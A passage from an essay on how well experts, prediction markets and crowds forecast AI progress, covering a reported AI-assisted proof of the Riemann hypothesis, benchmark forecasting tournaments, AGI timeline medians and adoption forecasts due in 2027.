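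Not every crowd forecast looks bad. Metaculus users ended at 58% on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, a question that had closed to new forecasts by January 2025 and did not require AI. In November 2025 they gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next one, on a question by the user isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

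Crowds did much worse on the Riemann hypothesis itself. In November 2025, a year before the proof, Metaculus's forecast date for one was December 2059. Zvi writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the date was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and was 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many users rarely update their forecasts, so the date they really expected was probably somewhat earlier. In October 2025, the 20 traders on Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* put the chance of no proof at 86%.

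Mathematicians did no better than the crowds. Thirty-five days before the proof, Terence Tao, one of the most eminent, suggested it would come "maybe 2050". Brian Conrey, a specialist on the problem, said he "really did not see this coming at all", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. Another mathematician, Daniel Litt, bet at even odds in December 2024 that nobody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and lost. Experts and crowds both expected the proof later than it came, so comparing their forecasts beforehand would have revealed very little about the error.

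The proof also moved market prices on other problems. Zvi quotes a report that a real-money market on whether anyone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within a week. If 5% had been the right price, the chance of it ever reaching 50% should have been at most one in ten. Zvi thought the old price was too low and the new one an overreaction. Someone who judged experts against that market would have reached opposite conclusions a week apart.

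The forecasts above include only one comparison of experts with markets, on a loosely matched question whose outcome is disputed. There seems to be no resolved AI question on which a group of experts and a real-money market forecast the same event, with the same wording, on the same day. The larger records compare experts with superforecasters or score a single crowd. Claims that AI experts are biased relative to prediction markets therefore rest on differences between forecasts that have not yet come due, rather than on a track record.

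### From test scores to AGI

Experts, superforecasters and Metaculus users all underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. Experts underestimated it less than superforecasters did in the one large tournament that compared the two groups. These results are evidence against the idea that experts in general expect AI to progress too quickly. If forecasts of AGI have the same error, the expert panel's median of 2050 is too late, and the Metaculus median of 2030 might be as well.

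There are good reasons to doubt that the tournament's results carry over in full to forecasts about AI's ability to do most work. Models that do well on exam-style tests can still be poor at most work. Mathematics and programming suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check the answers and a model can practise on millions of problems. Someone who expected AI to struggle with most office work might have been right about that and still have been wrong about every test score in the tournament.

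Many older predictions of human-level AI, such as Simon's and Good's, were also far too early. They conflict with the newer record less than they seem to, because they came from prominent individuals and because censoring makes the old forecasts look too early and the expert panel's first results look too late. The Metaculus tournament and the 2022 persuasion tournament deserve more weight than either, since they scored nearly everything that had come due. Their forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power, numbers of papers and green technology.

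Even if experts' AGI forecasts are too late, past results don't show how much to correct them. If experts overestimate every wait by a factor of 1.5, the panel's wait from 2026 would shrink from 24 years to 16, moving its date from 2050 to 2042. But that correction would have made the 2016 survey's forecasts worse, while the 2022 survey needed a much larger one. A forecaster can't know in advance whether the next few years will be more like those after the 2016 survey or those after the 2022 survey.

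Questions about how much people use AI may be more relevant to AGI than benchmarks are, and the first important ones come due at the end of 2027. The median expert on the panel expects driverless cars to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips that year, up from about 0.27% at the end of 2024. Mayland expects 2.2%, because he thinks regulators and factories will slow the rollout. The experts also expect AI-discovered drugs to account for 1.6% of sales of recently approved drugs, and AI to consume 4% of American electricity. If those forecasts prove too high, the experts will have overestimated how quickly people adopt AI, after underestimating how quickly its abilities would improve.
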